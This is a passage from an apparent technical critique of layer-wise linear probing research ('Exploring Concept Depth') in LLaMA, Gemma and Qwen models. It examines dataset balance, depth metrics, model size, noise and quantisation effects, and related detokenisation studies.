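The prompts also differ in format. The factual prompts give the instruction first and the statement last ("Judge the statement is True or False. The city of Tokyo is in Japan."). The film-review and coin-flip prompts put the instruction at the end. The StrategyQA prompt starts with a worked example about whether Queen Elizabeth will be buried in the Pantheon, then asks the actual question and tells the model to think step by step. If the probe reads the last token, that token belongs to the statement in Cities but to the step-by-step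 instruction in StrategyQA.

The datasets also differ in how much text a model has to combine. A Cities statement links two names in one short sentence, while the answer in the published Coinflip examples depends on what four people did in four separate sentences. Slobodkin and colleagues' objection to the BERT results also applies here, because a difference in depth between Cities and Coinflip could come from context length as much as from reasoning.

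The datasets also differ in size. An 8:2 split leaves about 4,800 training examples for HateEval and 400 for Coinflip, while a hidden state in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 entries. A probe trained on as few examples as Coinflip has can easily miss a weak signal in the early layers, which would make Coinflip seem to become decodable at a later layer than it does. Cutting every dataset to 500 items would be a simple way to check this.

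The split also doesn't quite fit the published Coinflip results. With 100 test questions, every accuracy would be a whole number of percentage points, but several, such as 0.475 and 0.825, are not. These may be averages over more than one run, or the test set may have been larger. In either case, a Coinflip accuracy near 0.5 has an uncertainty of several percentage points.

### Four datasets in LLaMA-13B

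The results from LLaMA-13B support the hypothesis most clearly. The model has 40 layers, so a relative depth of 25 per cent is layer 10 and 50 per cent is layer 20.

| Dataset | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, 25% depth | Accuracy, 50% depth | Share of above-chance peak reached by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.481 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 98% |
| Counterfact | 0.486 | 0.763 | 0.812 | 84% |
| StrategyQA | 0.567 | 0.676 | 0.763 | 67% |
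| Coinflip | 0.475 | 0.530 | 0.825 | 9% |

For Counterfact, the share in the last column is (0.763 − 0.5) / (0.812 − 0.5) = 0.84. The peak is the best of the six layers Jin and colleagues report, so an unlisted layer may do slightly better.

The calculation assumes that each label covers half of the test set. Accuracy and F1 together limit how wrong this can be. If $a$ is the accuracy, the true positives make up a share

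$$t = \frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

of all test examples. The share of positive labels must be at least $t$, and at most $t + (1-a)$, which is the case where every error is a missed positive. For Coinflip at half depth, accuracy is 0.825 and F1 is 0.819, so between 40 and 57 per cent of the labels are positive. The same calculation gives about 40 to 59 per cent for Counterfact, 40 to 64 for StrategyQA, and close to half for Cities.

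With the least favourable values within these limits, Counterfact's share would fall to 77 per cent and StrategyQA's to 29 per cent, but the order of the four datasets would stay the same.

Cities and Counterfact make the best comparison of the four, because both ask whether a short statement is true, using the same instruction. Cities has statements like the one about Tokyo, while a false one in Counterfact places Kanata South Ward in Wisconsin. A quarter of the way through the network, the probe is almost perfect on Cities but well short of its peak on Counterfact. The two kinds of statement are equally abstract, and those in Counterfact seem to be harder because the facts are less widely known.

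On the first layer, the Cities probe does slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.46 in LLaMA-13B, 0.44 in Gemma-7B and 0.46 in Qwen-1.8B. This is probably not due to chance, since chance errors should fall on both sides of 0.5. A likely reason is that the dataset contains a true and a false statement about each city, so a probe that has learned to associate "Zagreb" with "true" may be tested on the false statement about Zagreb. Hewitt and Liang warned that memorised words can inflate a probe's accuracy, but here memorising lowers it. The later rise to 0.985 therefore can't come from recognising city names, and the probe must be picking up something about how the city and the country are related.

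### The three groups

Jin and colleagues sort the datasets into three groups by the shape of their accuracy curves. They say models suddenly understand the task at intermediate layers on Cities, STSA, IMDb and Sarcasm, and already understand it at shallower layers on CommonClaim and HateEval. The third group, Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip, is more difficult for the models. They class the first two groups as easy and the third as complex.

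This grouping fits the abstract's ranking of factual, emotional and inferential tasks only in where it places the reasoning tasks. The three factual datasets are in three different groups. On LLaMA-13B's first layer, accuracy on the four emotional datasets is already between 0.69 and 0.73, while accuracy on Cities and Counterfact is at chance. A quarter of the way through the network, accuracy on Cities is higher than on any of the emotional datasets, but accuracy on Counterfact is still lower than on all of them.

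Lexical cues can explain why the emotional datasets are easier to classify from early layers. Words such as "nightmare" or "attractive" are strong clues to a film review's sentiment, and slurs are strong clues to hate speech, but no single word shows whether a statement about Zagreb is true. Readers would probably call sentiment more abstract than a city's location, even though it has better lexical cues.

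The boundary between the "sudden" and "shallow" groups is also odd. In LLaMA-13B, first-layer accuracy is 0.732 on IMDb and 0.719 on HateEval, so by the 0.7 threshold the model understands both at the first layer. The groups differ in how much accuracy improves afterwards, which is 21 percentage points on IMDb, 12 on HateEval and less than 2 on CommonClaim. A flat curve can mean either that the model finishes processing the concept in early layers or that the probe never learns much, as appears to happen with CommonClaim.

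### CommonClaim and the majority class

On CommonClaim, the first-layer probes in several models almost always predict the more common class. Accuracy and F1 are 0.740 and 0.031 in LLaMA-7B, 0.741 and 0.034 in LLaMA-13B, 0.737 and 0.053 in Gemma-7B, and 0.739 and 0.071 in Qwen-1.8B. This is why CommonClaim passes the 0.7 accuracy threshold at the first layer.

Gemma-2B is the exception. Its accuracy on CommonClaim is 0.582 at the first layer and 0.671 at two thirds of the depth, where F1 is 0.666. By the formula above, positive labels must make up between 33 and 66 per cent of its test set. The first-layer figures for LLaMA-7B imply at most 26 per cent, so the two models can't have had the same mix of labels. People originally labelled the statements in CommonClaim as true, false or neither, and these three labels can be reduced to two in more than one way, so perhaps the Gemma-2B run used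 a different version of the dataset.

With the more balanced labels in Gemma-2B, accuracy climbs slowly and doesn't reach 0.7 at any of the later layers for which Jin and colleagues give a clear figure. By the onset measure, CommonClaim becomes decodable at the first layer of LLaMA-7B and at no layer of Gemma-2B. Yet AUC hardly differs between the models, rising from 0.617 to 0.738 in LLaMA-7B and from 0.610 to 0.727 in Gemma-2B. In both, the probe starts with a weak signal and ends with a moderate one. The early onset in LLaMA-7B is caused by unbalanced labels and doesn't show that CommonClaim is an easy concept that models understand early.

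Accuracy can also be low when a concept is linearly decodable. On STSA, the probe for LLaMA-7B has an accuracy of 0.678 at the first layer, 0.513 a quarter of the way through and 0.847 at half depth. But at the quarter mark its AUC is 0.913, so it usually ranks positive reviews above negative ones. Its F1 of 0.676 is consistent with a probe that labels nearly every review positive. The information is still present at that layer, but the probe's decision threshold is in the wrong place.

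### Comparing depth with prompted difficulty

The circular definition of "easy" doesn't affect the separate ranking, which is based on the accuracy of three prompted chat models. The next table compares that ranking with depth in LLaMA-13B. It uses AUC to avoid the problem of class balance, and the last column again adjusts for chance.

| Dataset, hardest first | Mean accuracy of prompted models | AUC, layer 1 | AUC, 25% depth | Best AUC | Share of above-chance peak reached by 25% |
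|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | 0.592 | 0.509 | 0.590 | 0.886 | 23.3% |
| CommonClaim | 0.649 | 0.620 | 0.716 | 0.751 | 86.1% |
| Sarcasm | 0.660 | 0.756 | 0.972 | 0.983 | 97.7% |
| StrategyQA | 0.697 | 0.601 | 0.732 | 0.844 | 67.4% |
| Counterfact | 0.713 | 0.485 | 0.859 | 0.897 | 90.4% |
| HateEval | 0.763 | 0.807 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 98.6% |
| STSA | 0.912 | 0.769 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 99.2% |
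| Cities | 0.920 | 0.463 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 99.8% |
| IMDb | 0.938 | 0.795 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 99.0% |

CommonClaim and Sarcasm are among the three hardest datasets for the prompted models, yet both belong to groups that count as easy, so the groups agree poorly with the independent ranking by prompted accuracy. The last column, which gives the share of its peak that the probe has reached a quarter of the way through the model, agrees with that ranking much better. Its Spearman rank correlation with prompted accuracy is 0.87, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With nine datasets, a correlation above about 0.7 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

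This result is better evidence for the hypothesis than the three groups are. Counting only the gain after the first layer still gives a correlation of 0.82, so lexical cues on that layer aren't responsible for the result. But five of the nine datasets are within about two percentage points of each other in the last column, so their order means little, and the correlation mostly reflects the gap between those five and the other four.

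The agreement is weaker in other models. The same calculation gives 0.63 for LLaMA-7B, 0.60 for Gemma-7B and only 0.13 for Qwen-1.8B. The factual datasets account for Qwen's low figure. Its AUC on Cities is 0.626 at a quarter of the depth and 0.997 at half depth, and Counterfact goes from 0.541 to 0.767 over the same layers. Sentiment and sarcasm are already most of the way to their peaks at a quarter of the depth. Cities is the second slowest dataset to become decodable in Qwen-1.8B, although it is the second easiest for the prompted models. Model size may be part of the explanation, since Jin and colleagues report that concepts generally become decodable earlier in larger models.

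Prompted accuracy is a rough measure of difficulty, too. The three chat models disagree substantially about which datasets are hard.

| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | 0.508 | 0.762 | 0.506 |
| StrategyQA | 0.704 | 0.880 | 0.507 |
| Counterfact | 0.528 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| HateEval | 0.764 | 0.730 | 0.795 |
| Sarcasm | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.645 |

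Averaging the three models' scores makes StrategyQA look moderately hard, although one model does well on it and another performs at chance. For GPT-4o-mini, the hardest datasets are Sarcasm, CommonClaim and HateEval, which are all harder than the three datasets in the "complex" group. Using only GPT-4o-mini's scores lowers the correlation for LLaMA-13B from 0.87 to 0.55.

Sarcasm may be hard for a prompted model but easy for a probe because the probe is trained on thousands of labelled headlines. The sarcastic headlines in this dataset come from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the others from HuffPost, so the probe can learn each site's house style. The prompted model is given only the headline and the question, without an explanation of how the dataset defines sarcasm. Hate speech annotators also follow rules that aren't included in the prompt. In these cases, low prompted accuracy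 may reflect unclear labels more than a concept that needs many layers.

### Jumping and converging points

Jin and colleagues summarise each accuracy curve with two numbers. Both start from the ratio between the accuracies of neighbouring layers,

$$\beta_l = \frac{a_l}{a_{l-1}}.$$

The jumping point is the relative depth of the first layer at which accuracy rises by at least 10 per cent:

$$J = \min\left\{\frac{l}{L} : \beta_l \geq 1.1\right\}.$$

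The converging point is supposed to mark where accuracy levels off. Its formula takes the deepest layer at which accuracy hardly changes from the layer before:

$$C = \max\left\{\frac{l}{L} : |\beta_l - 1| < \varepsilon\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Below are invented accuracies for a ten-layer model, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
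|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ratio to previous layer | – | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The jumping point is layer 4, as expected. The curve visibly levels off at layer 7, but layers 8, 9 and 10 are also flat, and the formula takes the last flat layer, so the converging point is layer 10. Replacing the maximum with a minimum doesn't help, because it would select layer 2, where accuracy is flat at chance. Defining the converging point as the first layer from which all later ratios stay within the tolerance matches the intention and gives layer 7.

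The formula as written gives the deepest possible converging point to a concept whose accuracy levels off early and stays there, and a shallower one to a concept whose accuracy falls steeply in the last few layers. That would be close to the opposite of the measure's purpose.

The reported results for HateEval seem inconsistent. It is in the group that models understand in shallow layers, and LLaMA-13B's accuracy on it is 0.832 at a quarter of the depth and 0.835 at the end. Yet when Jin and colleagues compare the three model families, they name HateEval, along with Counterfact, as a dataset on which models converge "at significantly deeper layers". The formula would give a late converging point for a curve that is flat to the end. A more sensible definition could also give one if accuracy rose slightly in the late layers, and in LLaMA-7B and Gemma-7B the best of the listed accuracies on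 HateEval is at the last layer. The converging points are therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly how Jin and colleagues calculated them, and the accuracies and AUCs at fixed depths are a safer basis for comparison.

Jumping points are clearly defined, but noise can easily produce false ones when accuracy is near chance. A 10 per cent rise is only five percentage points when accuracy is 0.5, compared with eight when it is 0.8. If a probe were guessing on 200 test questions, with independent errors at each layer, its accuracy would rise by five points or more at about one layer in six. In practice false jumps will be rarer, because the test questions are the same at every layer and the errors at neighbouring layers are therefore correlated. But a few are still likely over dozens of layers on a dataset as small as Coinflip.

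A real improvement may also have no jumping point. In LLaMA-13B, accuracy on IMDb rises from 0.732 at the first layer to 0.942 at the tenth. If that rise were spread evenly, it would be less than 3 per cent per layer, too little to count as a jump, but the same rise over two layers would count. Since models differ in their number of layers, the measure can give different results for curves that look identical when plotted against relative depth. It would also count the recovery from a failed boundary like the one on STSA as a jump.

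### Falling accuracy in the last layers

On the reasoning tasks, probes perform best around the middle of the network and worse at the end. The drop is much larger in some models than in others.

| Dataset and model | Best listed accuracy | Relative depth of the best | Accuracy at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, LLaMA-13B | 0.763 | 50% | 0.693 |
| StrategyQA, Gemma-7B | 0.733 | 67% | 0.604 |
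| Coinflip, LLaMA-7B | 0.915 | 50% | 0.815 |
| Coinflip, LLaMA-13B | 0.825 | 50% | 0.645 |
| Coinflip, Gemma-7B | 0.880 | 67% | 0.570 |

The drops of 18 points or more on Coinflip are too large for a small test set to explain. By contrast, accuracy on Cities stays at about 0.99 in LLaMA-13B.

The most plausible explanation is that a language model predicts the next token from the final hidden state, so its last layers have to turn whatever it has worked out into scores for possible next tokens. Information that doesn't affect the next token need not stay easy to decode. The StrategyQA prompt fits this explanation well. It ends with an instruction to think step by step, so the next token should begin a line of reasoning and depend little on whether the final answer is yes or no.

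Coinflip fits less well, because its prompt ends by asking for the answer. If the model had worked out whether the coin was heads up and were about to say so, a probe should decode the label as well from the last layer as from earlier ones. Perhaps the model doesn't use the information that the probe finds in the middle layers. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which are similar in size to some of the probed models, answered Coinflip questions at chance when prompted. Jin and colleagues didn't prompt the models they probed, so their data can't show whether this explanation is right. One could test it by asking LLaMA-13B the questions and training a second set of probes to predict its answers, right or wrong. If those probes improve over the layers where the probes for the correct answer get worse, the model is replacing a correct intermediate result with a wrong answer.

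Another possible cause is that the information is still present but in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Li and Subramani found for the dictionary forms of words in late layers. Easy tasks may also lose signal without losing accuracy. A probe that separates true from false statements about cities by a wide margin can lose much of that margin before any of its answers change, but a small loss can change the answers of a probe that barely separates the classes in StrategyQA.

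The late fall in accuracy on reasoning tasks also affects which tasks count as deep. In LLaMA-7B, the best listed accuracies for StrategyQA and Coinflip come at half depth, while those for HateEval, STSA and IMDb come at the last layer. Ranking by peak layer would therefore make the reasoning tasks shallower than three of the four emotional ones, reversing the order in the abstract. The order supports the hypothesis when depth is measured by how early a probe gets close to its best accuracy. This measure also makes more sense for these datasets, because accuracy on sentiment improves little after the middle layers and the late fall on reasoning tasks has little to do with when the model first computes the answer.

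## Whether larger models reach the same concept earlier

*Exploring Concept Depth* tests nine models from three families. According to Jin and colleagues, larger models within a family reach higher peak accuracy and have an earlier converging point (the relative depth at which accuracy is meant to level off). They name two exceptions. Coinflip is hard even for the larger models, and on IMDb the converging point fluctuates as size increases, which they attribute to the models' different numbers of layers.

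The claim that larger models do better mostly holds. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the probe's accuracy on Counterfact at half depth rises from 0.680 to 0.791. The clearest exception is Coinflip, where accuracy at half depth falls from 0.915 in LLaMA-7B to 0.825 in LLaMA-13B. In Gemma, though, the best listed accuracy on Coinflip rises from 0.695 in the 2B model to 0.880 in the 7B model. With so few test questions, neither change is strong evidence about the effect of size in general.

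It is harder to establish that larger models reach a concept earlier, partly because of how the converging point is defined. Jin and colleagues count accuracy as flat when it changes by less than 3 per cent from one layer to the next, but the size of that change depends on how many layers share the rise. Suppose accuracy climbs from 0.85 to 0.95 over a fifth of the network. In a 15-layer model, the climb takes three layers at about 3.8 per cent each, so none of them counts as flat. In a 30-layer model, it takes six layers at about 1.9 per cent each, so all six do. Even if the converging point is the first layer after which accuracy stays flat, the deeper model will seem to converge earlier on an identical curve. Larger models usually have more layers, so this bias favours the claim, but comparing accuracies at fixed depths avoids it.

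### Layer 8 of 32 and layer 10 of 40

Whether a larger model reaches a concept earlier can depend on whether depth means the layer number or the fraction of the model's layers, called relative depth. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and LLaMA-13B has 40. If a concept became decodable at layer 9 in both models, its relative depth would be 28 per cent in the smaller model and 22.5 per cent in the larger one, so the larger model would be earlier by relative depth even though both needed the same number of layers. If the concept became decodable a quarter of the way through both models, that would be layer 8 in the smaller model and layer 10 in the larger one, so the larger model would need two more layers even though the relative depth was the same.

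Whether to define "earlier" by absolute or relative depth depends on the question. Absolute depth better measures how many steps of computation a concept takes, while relative depth shows how a model divides its layers between tasks. The LLaMA results allow a partial comparison on both scales.

| Dataset and score | 7B, layer 8 (25%) | 7B, layer 16 (50%) | 13B, layer 10 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, accuracy | 0.930 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
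| Counterfact, accuracy | 0.684 | 0.797 | 0.763 |
| IMDb, accuracy | 0.914 | 0.941 | 0.942 |
| STSA, AUC | 0.913 | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| Coinflip, accuracy | 0.615 | 0.915 | 0.530 |

By relative depth, the 13B model is ahead on every dataset here except Coinflip. Comparing absolute depth would require layer 10 of the 7B model, which isn't listed, but its score presumably lies between those for layers 8 and 16. On IMDb and STSA, layer 10 of the larger model matches or beats layer 16 of the smaller one, so the larger model probably reaches these concepts earlier by both measures. The STSA result needs some caution because that probe's decision threshold is misplaced in LLaMA-7B.

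The results on Cities and Counterfact are inconclusive. Linear interpolation between layers 8 and 16 would put the 7B model's accuracy at layer 10 at 0.947 on Cities and 0.712 on Counterfact, both below the 13B model's. But accuracy rarely changes linearly across layers, and a steep rise just after layer 8 would remove the difference.

In Gemma, comparing models by relative depth and by absolute depth can even give opposite results. On IMDb, the 2B model has an accuracy of 0.884 a quarter of the way through its 18 layers and 0.941 at layer 9. The 7B model has 28 layers and reaches 0.900 at layer 7, a quarter of the way through, so it is slightly ahead by relative depth. Linear interpolation between the 2B model's two accuracies gives roughly 0.915 at layer 7, so the smaller model is slightly ahead by absolute depth. Both gaps are about as large as the standard error on 400 test reviews, so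 neither supports a conclusion.

### Five sizes of Qwen

The Qwen family is more useful because it includes pairs of models with the same number of layers: the 0.5B and 1.8B models have 24, and the 4B and 14B models have 40. Within each pair, comparing the models by absolute or relative depth gives the same result. The table shows accuracy at a quarter of each model's depth. For the three largest models, results are matched to sizes by inference from their order and layer counts.

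| Model | Layers | Quarter mark | Cities | Counterfact | IMDb | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 24 | layer 6 | 0.731 | 0.520 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 24 | layer 6 | 0.583 | 0.521 | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| Qwen-4B | 40 | layer 10 | 0.806 | 0.556 | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | layer 8 | 0.858 | 0.558 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| Qwen-14B | 40 | layer 10 | 0.865 (F1) | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.874 |

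The F1 score for Cities in the largest model is close enough to accuracy for this comparison, since the two differ by less than a point in the other four Qwen models.

On Cities, larger models do not consistently reach high accuracy earlier. At layer 6, accuracy is 15 percentage points lower in the 1.8B model than in the 0.5B model. With about 300 test statements, the standard error of each figure is below three points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. By half depth, however, the 1.8B model is ahead, at 0.975 against 0.935. Someone comparing only these two models might have concluded that factual concepts become decodable later as models grow.

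The rest of the table is more favorable to Jin and colleagues' claim. From 4B to 14B, accuracy at layer 10 rises on all four datasets. The comparison between 4B and 7B is more informative because the 7B model has fewer layers. On Cities, IMDb and Sarcasm, it is more accurate at layer 8 than the 4B model is at layer 10, so it is ahead by both absolute and relative depth. From 7B to 14B, accuracy improves noticeably only on Counterfact.

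Parameter count and layer count measure different kinds of size. Qwen-7B has more parameters than Qwen-4B because its layers are wider, so each layer can do more. Treating "larger" as a single quantity confuses the effect of wider layers on concept depth with the effect of additional layers.

### Mapping a shallow model onto a deeper one

Researchers can study the effect of additional layers without choosing a concept by directly comparing the hidden states of two models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B this way to find out whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation or spreads the same computation over more layers.

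They trained a separate linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. Let $h_l^{S}$ be the small model's hidden state at layer $l$, $h_m^{B}$ the big model's hidden state at layer $m$, and $f_{l,m}$ the map between those layers. The relative error is

$$E_{l,m} = \frac{\lVert h_m^{B} - f_{l,m}(h_l^{S}) \rVert}{\lVert h_m^{B} \rVert}.$$

An error of zero means the small model's layer predicts the large model's layer perfectly. Both models must split text into the same tokens, so that their hidden states correspond to the same pieces of text. Csordás and colleagues also wanted models trained independently, because a small model trained to imitate the large one might resemble it for that reason alone.

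Csordás and colleagues predicted the layers of a deeper model from those of a shallow one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. When the prediction errors are plotted with one model's layers on each axis, the low errors form a diagonal. If the deeper model did new work in its extra layers, those layers should be hard to predict, and the number of predictable layers should be close to the shallow model's total. The researchers conclude that the deeper model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the shallow one and takes smaller steps towards its prediction.

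For concept depth, this suggests that a concept first decodable at layer 12 of a 24-layer model should become decodable around layer 20 of a 40-layer model. Relative depth would stay at 50 per cent and absolute depth would increase. The connection with probes is direct. A linear probe on the large model computes $\theta^{\top} h_m^{B}$. If the map were exact, with $h_m^{B} = W h_l^{S}$ for some matrix $W$, then

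$$\theta^{\top} h_m^{B} = (W^{\top}\theta)^{\top} h_l^{S},$$

and the right-hand side is a linear probe on the small model that gives the same answers. With an exact map between equal relative depths, no concept could be linearly decodable in the large model before it was decodable in the small one, as measured by relative depth. That would flatly contradict the claim that larger models grasp concepts earlier.

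The maps aren't exact, however, and their error is measured over the whole hidden state, while a concept may take up very little of it. A relative error of 0.2, for example, leaves 4 per cent of the vector's squared length unexplained. If the direction that carries the truth of a statement accounts for only 1 per cent, the map could miss it completely and still have an error that low. A diagonal also shows only which layers match best, so a shift of one or two layers in a particular concept would be hard to see.

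We would also expect a rough diagonal because the first and last layers of the two models tend to match whatever happens between them. The first layers are still close to the embeddings of the same tokens, and the last layers prepare to predict the same next token. But this doesn't explain why the match advances evenly through the middle, since the large model could have repeated the small model's steps in its first half and used the rest for something else. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for stretching in general, though it covers one pair of models and doesn't test any particular concept.

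### Higher accuracy can look like earlier onset

The two findings are easier to reconcile if accuracy rises over the same relative depths in larger models but reaches a higher level. For example, if accuracy rises steadily from 0.5 over the first half of the layers in both a small and a large model, a small model that levels off at 0.80 passes the 0.70 threshold at 33 per cent depth, and a large one that levels off at 0.95 passes it at 22 per cent.

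To correct for this, the next table shows how far the score is above chance at a quarter of the depth, as a fraction of the same margin at half depth. The score is accuracy for Counterfact and AUC for StrategyQA, and chance is 0.5 for both.

| Model | Counterfact, 25% | Counterfact, 50% | Share | StrategyQA, 25% | StrategyQA, 50% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 0.520 | 0.680 | 11% | 0.630 | 0.686 | 70% |
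| Qwen-1.8B | 0.521 | 0.688 | 11% | 0.638 | 0.726 | 61% |
| Qwen-4B | 0.556 | 0.731 | 24% | 0.625 | 0.782 | 44% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.558 | 0.771 | 21% | 0.645 | 0.775 | 53% |
| Qwen-14B | 0.621 | 0.791 | 42% | 0.637 | 0.835 | 41% |

On Counterfact, the shares rise from 11 to 42 per cent as the Qwen models get larger. They would stay constant if height were the whole explanation, so the truth of these statements becomes decodable earlier in the larger models, relative to its final level. The share also rises in LLaMA, from 62 per cent in the 7B model to 84 per cent in the 13B model. In Gemma, measured against the best listed accuracy, it falls from 66 per cent in the 2B model to 59 per cent in the 7B model.

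StrategyQA shows the opposite pattern. Its AUC hardly changes with model size at a quarter of the depth but rises by 15 points at half depth. The probe may be using the same superficial cues in the early layers of every model, with the gains from size coming after the quarter mark. An accuracy threshold of 0.70 would hide this, because accuracy at half depth is 0.619 in the 0.5B model and 0.705 in the 4B model. The larger model would appear to reach the concept earlier, even though nearly all of the improvement happens in later layers.

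### The order of concepts changes with size

Size doesn't shift every concept by the same amount, since Counterfact moves forward and StrategyQA moves back. By these shares, StrategyQA is far ahead of Counterfact in Qwen-0.5B and level with it in Qwen-14B. In both LLaMA models, StrategyQA has about two thirds of its half-depth accuracy above chance (65 and 67 per cent), while Counterfact is slightly behind it in the smaller model and well ahead in the larger one. Coinflip falls from 28 to 9 per cent, although its small test set makes that figure unreliable.

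One possible explanation is that larger models store more obscure facts and can retrieve them in fewer layers, while multi-step questions still need a sequence of layers regardless of how many facts are stored. That would fit the idea that depth is more closely tied to the number of steps than to other kinds of difficulty. But Counterfact and StrategyQA also differ in prompt format and length, and two datasets are not enough to separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning.

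Diera and Scherp probed models with a wider range of sizes, from Pythia-70M (6 layers) through GPT-2 (12) to Llama 3.1 8B (32). Peak probe accuracy rose with model size, from 0.68 to 0.73 to 0.98 for antonyms and from 0.49 to 0.54 to 0.74 for synonyms. Diera and Scherp report the same order of difficulty in all three models, with antonyms easiest, then hyponyms (more specific words), hypernyms (more general words) and synonyms. In Llama, however, accuracy averaged over the layers is lower for hypernyms (0.66) than for synonyms (0.72), which reverses their reported order, and the peak accuracies for the two are practically equal.

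That order is based on probe accuracy, which can stay the same while depths change. The order of the peak layers is inconsistent partly because relative depth is coarse in a model with few layers. Moving the peak by one layer shifts its relative depth by about a fifth of the network in Pythia-70M, compared with about a thirtieth in Llama. The three models also come from different families and were trained on different data, so even a clear trend across them couldn't be attributed to size alone.

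## Input noise and reduced numerical precision

Jin and colleagues also ran two tests on a single model, which avoids the many differences between models of different sizes. In one they added meaningless text to the input, and in the other they stored the weights less precisely. They report that both changes delayed the rise in probe accuracy to later layers. If this holds generally, the depth of a concept depends on how clean the text is and how precisely the weights are stored, as well as on the concept and the model.

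### Random strings and rounded weights in Gemma-2B

For the noise test, Jin and colleagues put either "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each prompt. Each string had a 50 per cent chance of being used regardless of the label, so it contained no information about the answer. They then compared the probes' accuracy at each layer with their accuracy on unchanged prompts.

The other test used quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so most weights have to change slightly. The simplest method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a fixed step $s$:

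$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

Reducing numerical precision rounds a model's weights. With a step of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Each error is small, but the errors accumulate across layers and affect the hidden states. Jin and colleagues compared weights stored with 32, 16 and 8 bits.

Jin and colleagues show the results for Gemma-2B on film reviews (STSA) and headlines (Sarcasm). With noise, the accuracy curve shifts towards later layers. Accuracy also rises more slowly with 8-bit weights, while 16 and 32 bits give nearly the same curve. They don't quantify the delay. Without noise, accuracy on STSA climbs from 0.666 at the first layer to 0.872 a quarter of the way through the model's 18 layers, then gains only about four more percentage points. Any delay in this rise therefore happens within a few layers.

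This is narrow evidence for a general claim. Gemma-2B is a small model, "aaa" and "bbb" are very mild noise, and both datasets are about the tone of a short text and belong to the groups that Jin and colleagues call easy. The concept-depth hypothesis would be more interesting if noise delayed hard concepts more than easy ones, but testing that would require at least one hard dataset.

### Three explanations for a later rise

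When words are misspelled, the early layers may have to recover the intended input before the model can work on the concept. Adding "aaa" leaves every word of the review intact, so the model would at most need to work out that the string is irrelevant.

Alternatively, the noise may add variation to the hidden states that the probe has to ignore. In a simple model of this, the hidden state is

$$h = \mu + y\,v + z\,u + \varepsilon,$$

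where $\mu$ is the average hidden state, $y$ is the label (1 or −1), $v$ is the direction that carries it, $z$ is 1 for "aaa" and −1 for "bbb", $u$ is the direction in which the two strings differ, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. The probe's score then includes the term $z\,\theta^{\top}u$, which pushes it up or down at random. A probe whose weights $\theta$ are perpendicular to $u$ avoids this completely and loses only the part of $v$ that lies along $u$. Giving up one direction out of about two thousand should cost very little, and some 5,500 training reviews should be enough to find it. Added variation is therefore a weak explanation unless the string affects different reviews in different ways.

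The probe may also be undertrained. Fitting that stops after a fixed number of steps can end further from the best solution when the data are noisier or the hidden states have a different scale. These probes sometimes fail to find a good boundary, as happened with STSA in LLaMA-7B.

Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Putting "aaa" before every text would remove the random variation but keep the irrelevant string, so any remaining delay couldn't come from the variation. Training each probe on the same examples until its loss stopped falling would remove any delay caused by undertraining. If the delay remained after both changes, the model itself would probably be the cause. One could then train probes on clean text and test them on noisy text. If the model recovers the input, these probes should do badly in early layers and approach their accuracy on clean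 text in later ones.

### Putting split words back together

Early layers recover some kinds of damaged input. The best evidence comes from words that the tokeniser splits into pieces, such as "unhappiness", which can become "un", "h" and "appiness". Researchers call rejoining these pieces detokenisation. Most of the evidence for it comes from hidden states, but *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) studies it using only a model's weights.

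Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. They counted a word as recovered if the closest embedding was that of the original word. The recovery rate began to rise after the fourth layer, peaked at over 80 per cent around layer 15 of 32, and then fell.

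The model has probably put the word together before layer 15. The test requires the hidden state to look like an input embedding, but a hidden state can carry the word's meaning without looking like one. For words that the tokeniser always splits, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. This worked best with hidden states from layers 5 to 7, where the model repeated 64 per cent of the words correctly. The two tests used different words, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the choice of test can change the apparent depth by eight layers or more.

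Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used interventions to find the depth more directly. They compared each artificially split word with its intact form near the end of the network. In Llama2-7B, "po" plus "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but "err" plus "or" had a similarity of only 0.48 with "error". They then took the hidden state of a successful word's last piece at one layer and copied it into the run for a failed word. If the later layers went on to represent the successful word, the copied state must already have contained most of the information needed to do so.

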